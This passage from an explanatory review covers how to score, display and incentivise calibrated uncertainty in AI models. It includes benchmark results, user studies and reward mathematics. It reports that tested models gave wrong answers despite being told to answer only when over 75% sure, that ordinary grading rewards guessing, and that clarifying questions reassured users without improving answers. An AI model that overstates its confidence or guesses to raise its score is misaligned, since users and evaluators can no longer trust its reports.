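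The table shows the expected score for three answers under three penalties. A model should abstain wherever the number is negative.

| Penalty $L$ | Threshold $t$ | Answer 60% likely right | 80% likely right | 95% likely right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| 3 | 75% | −0.6 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| 9 | 90% | −3.0 | −1.0 | 0.5 |

Test designers have penalized wrong answers for decades, but they usually don't tell the model about the penalty, so it can't adjust its answers. A model that is told the penalty can guess freely in a quiz and hold back when an error would be serious, as students do in exams. Testers can also ask the same question under several penalties to see whether the model adjusts.

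Kalai and colleagues tried this on the SimpleQA questions with Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. They wanted to know whether open rubrics would reward a developer for reducing hallucinations. As the method of reducing them, they used the consistency check described earlier, in which the model answers twice and abstains if the answers disagree. Under ordinary grading this check lowered the accuracy of all four models. These are the average scores when the question stated the rule:

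| Model | No penalty | No penalty, with check | Penalty of 1 | Penalty of 1, with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 | 0.73 | 0.46 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 | 0.51 | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.46 | 0.47 | 0.14 | 0.17 |

The check now helps in every case, so a developer who adopted it would rise in the rankings. The gains without a penalty for errors are weaker evidence than the others, because the researchers changed the check for those cases. They had the model pick the better of its two answers instead of abstaining, since abstaining is pointless when errors aren't penalized.

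Stating the penalty also changed the models' behaviour without any check. When the researchers deducted a point per error without telling the models, GPT-5 averaged 0.05 and Grok 4 0.02. When they announced the deduction, the scores rose to 0.18 and 0.22.

The models didn't adjust nearly enough to larger penalties. Without the check, all four did worse than a model that always abstains, at $L = 9$ as well as at $L = 3$. This means that at $L = 3$, more than a quarter of the answers each model chose to give were wrong, although the question included an instruction to answer only if it was more than 75% sure. At $L = 9$, more than a tenth were wrong. These models date from 2025, and newer ones may do better.

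Open rubrics are closely related to Damani and colleagues' reward. Kalai and colleagues also describe an equivalent form of the scoring in which a right answer earns 1, abstaining earns $t$ and a wrong answer earns 0. Suppose that a model states a confidence $q$, and that the grader then picks $t$ at random between 0 and 1 and counts the model as answering only if $q$ is greater than $t$. Its average score is

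$$S = \begin{cases} q + \dfrac{1-q^2}{2} & \text{if the answer is right} \\[2ex] \dfrac{1-q^2}{2} & \text{if it is wrong} \end{cases}$$

Doubling $S$ and subtracting 1 gives $2q - q^2$ for a right answer and $-q^2$ for a wrong one, which is the reward with the squared penalty. A model trained on that reward is in effect trained for every threshold at once, and anyone who reads its confidence can apply their own threshold.

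Open rubrics should take test designers little work to adopt, since they add a sentence to existing questions. But people using a chatbot almost never say how much an error would harm them, and Kalai and colleagues accept that ordinary tests are closer to real use in this respect. Open rubrics also score responses only as right answers, wrong answers or abstentions. A wrong answer that begins "I would guess" loses as many points as one stated flatly, so the rubrics teach a model when to abstain but not how to hedge. The researchers say it would be desirable to extend the scoring to hedged answers.

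### Showing uncertainty on the screen

A product can display the model's confidence next to an answer without changing the answer's wording. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) tested three such displays in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*. Their 192 participants each answered eight hard yes-or-no questions about medicine with help from stored GPT-4o mini answers, half of which were wrong. Participants could also open links in the answers or search the web.

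One group saw no measure of uncertainty. A second saw a bar with a single score for the whole answer. A third saw a diagram that split the answer into a central claim and the arguments for and against it, each with its own score. The fourth saw the answer with each word shaded red according to how low a probability the model had assigned it.

| Display | Agreed with right answers | Agreed with wrong answers | Own answers right |
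|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83% | 52% | 66% |
| One score | 77% | 55% | 62% |
| A score for each argument | 82% | 52% | 65% |
| Shading for each word | 89% | 57% | 65% |

People who saw shaded words agreed with the model 73% of the time, significantly more often than the 67% for people who were shown no uncertainty information. The shading raised agreement with right and wrong answers by about the same amount, and since there were equally many of each, people's own answers didn't improve. None of the three displays made a significant difference to accuracy.

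Shading might do better with a more reliable model. If people's agreement with the model rose by the same six points or so on every answer, and the model was right 90% of the time, their accuracy would rise by nearly five points. But that gain would come from trusting the model more, which isn't what a display of uncertainty is for.

People checked answers less often when they saw the diagram. The share of answers for which they opened a link fell from 56% to 32%, and the share for which they searched the web fell from 34% to 25%. They were also less confident in their own answers than people who saw no uncertainty. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that the diagram gave people enough information to judge the answer without looking elsewhere. One participant said they didn't check because the tool had summarized all the key information. But the scores were not good enough to justify checking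 less, since they came from the same model that had written the wrong answers.

The poor results may therefore be due more to the scores than to the displays. The researchers deliberately used common but flawed ways of estimating uncertainty, and note that these often make a model look too sure of its wrong answers. Each display also used a different kind of score, so the experiment can't show whether the amount of detail, the visual format or the quality of the scores made the difference. Shading can also mislead readers because a model can be uncertain about which word to use without being uncertain about the fact. If "Hawaii" and "Honolulu" are both likely words for Barack Obama's birthplace, the one it uses will turn red even though both are correct.

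In the similar medical experiment by Kim and colleagues, first-person hedges did improve people's answers. Those hedges opened the sentence and appeared in half of the answers, whereas here each group saw the same kind of display on every answer. A sentence that begins "I'm not sure" is also harder to misread than a half-red paragraph.

### Helping readers choose what to check

Mei, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *U-Lens*, argue that a reader who notices uncertainty still has to decide which doubts matter and what to do about them. They first watched 12 people read long answers from a model and mark whatever seemed doubtful. People marked single words, whole sentences, whole passages, and sometimes the relation between two sentences. One reader noticed an answer in which something was observed in 1054 but first detected in 1968. Each date might look correct on its own, so shading individual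 words would probably not reveal the contradiction.

The U-Lens system collects the doubtful points in an answer and ranks them. It explains each concern and offers ways to respond. In a test, 18 people who could do only a limited amount of checking worked more efficiently with U-Lens than with a display of confidence cues. They also directed their effort better and found the task less demanding.

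This is more promising than adding detail to a display, since it takes the reader's limited time into account. But the study had only 18 people and compared the method with another display of uncertainty. Judging by the medical experiment, that is a weak baseline, because people there did no better with such displays than with none. The ranking also depends on the same imperfect signals as every other method here, so an error made with high confidence may never reach the top of the list.

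### Asking before answering

Some wrong answers come from questions that leave out information the model needs, and hedging is a poor way to fix them. If someone asks how to block calls "on my phone", the model should ask which phone. In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) studied how such clarifying questions affect the reader's attention afterwards.

In the study, 180 people faced everyday decisions such as choosing an apartment or planning a trip, each with firm requirements. For half of the participants, the assistant first asked two questions about their preferences. Each participant received three recommendations, one that met all the requirements and two that each broke one. In one scenario, the buyer needed a smart lock installed within a week. The assistant asked whether the buyer wanted to install it personally, then recommended a lock that fit the answer but would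 take two weeks to arrive.

| | No questions first | Two questions first |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted a correct recommendation unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Accepted a faulty recommendation unchanged | 39% | 52% |
| Average time spent reviewing | 81 seconds | 55 seconds |

People who had answered questions were more satisfied and felt better understood, but they looked less carefully. Acceptance rose by 15 points for correct recommendations and 13 points for faulty ones, so people were about as good as before at telling the two apart. They were more easily misled about topics the assistant had asked about, accepting 60% of faulty recommendations when the fault concerned one of those topics, compared with 43% when it concerned something else.

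Some of the extra acceptance was deserved, because the recommendations that followed questions matched people's preferences, the others matched them only by chance, and people could ask for changes based on taste. The result also doesn't count against questions that clarify what the user means. If ChatGPT had asked the man who ate sodium bromide what he wanted it for, he would probably have been better off. But Zheng and colleagues show that a question can reassure people without making the answer more reliable, so an assistant that asks about preferences should probably also say which requirements it has checked.

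### Could a model just hedge everything?

People often complain that a model could protect itself by adding "I may be wrong" to every sentence, which would tell readers nothing. Some measures don't prevent this. For example, a model that always says "fifty-fifty" gets a high faithfulness score.

The squared penalty does better. Take a model whose answers vary in their probability $p$ of being right, with an average of $\bar p$. If it states $\bar p$ every time, its words are calibrated and its average reward is $\bar p^2$. If it states the right probability for each answer, its average reward is

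$$\mathbb{E}[p^2] = \bar p^2 + \text{Var}(p)$$

The difference is the variance of $p$, so the more a model's answers vary in how likely they are to be right, the more it gains by giving each one its own probability. For example, if half of its answers are 90% likely to be right and half are 30% likely, the model scores 0.36 by always giving 60% and 0.45 by giving each answer its correct probability.

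With a good enough signal, a model can also hedge rarely. Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers, 900 that are each 99% likely to be right and 100 that are each 55% likely. It will make about 54 errors. If it hedges only the 100 doubtful answers, the hedges will cover about 45 of those errors. Hedging all 1,000 would cover the other nine, but readers who checked every hedged answer would have ten times as many to check.

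### Would anyone buy a doubtful chatbot?

Companies have reason to worry that customers prefer confidence. In one experiment by Zhou and colleagues, far fewer participants wanted to work again with the hesitant agent than with the confident one. But the hesitant agent hedged throughout, so the result may not apply to a model that hedges one answer in ten.

In the study of clarifying questions, people were more satisfied with the assistant whose mistakes they caught less often. A company that tuned its product using satisfaction surveys would keep the questions and never learn about the mistakes. Companies that care about overreliance therefore need to plant known errors and count how many of them users accept, as Zheng and colleagues did.

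Open rubrics address only part of this problem. They would make a cautious model look better on leaderboards, which developers care about, but they wouldn't make users like reading "I'm not sure". The commercial case for hedging is probably strongest where customers bear the consequences of mistakes themselves. A law firm that might have to withdraw an invented precedent has a clear reason to want a warning, while someone settling an argument about a film has very little reason to want one.

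### Who sets the threshold?

No single threshold for abstaining suits everyone, because the confidence an answer needs depends on the stakes. Suppose a model is 80% sure of its answers to a pub quiz player and to a patient asking about a dose. If it abstains below 90% confidence, it withholds a useful answer from the quiz player, but if its threshold is 50%, it gives the patient an answer with a one-in-five chance of being wrong.

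Hedging handles this better than abstaining. If an answer comes with a stated confidence of about 80%, the quiz player can use it and the patient can look it up. This works only if readers interpret the confidence as intended and have a way to check the answer, so developers must still make the decision in some cases. When the possible harm is severe and the user can't easily check, as with an elevator's load limit, a product should probably abstain or send the user to a better source.

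A model could also estimate the stakes from the question and the conversation. Graders could reward this by penalizing errors more heavily on questions where mistakes are more dangerous, without announcing the penalties. They would have to agree on how much worse a wrong drug dose is than a wrong birthday, for example, and Kalai and colleagues note that assessing different harms is hard.

Published rules give models limited help in deciding when to answer. OpenAI's Model Spec sets out how the company wants its models to behave. According to Kalai and colleagues, the December 2025 version ranks a correct answer above no answer, and no answer above a wrong one, without attaching numbers. This ranking conflicts with most leaderboards, which treat no answer and a wrong answer as equally bad. But it is consistent with any penalty for errors greater than zero. A model could follow it by answering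 whenever it is more than 1% sure, if the penalty is a hundredth of a point, or only once it is 99% sure, if the penalty is 99 points. If developers published the penalty they assume for different kinds of question, such as casual, legal and medical ones, outsiders could test whether their models' answers are consistent with it.
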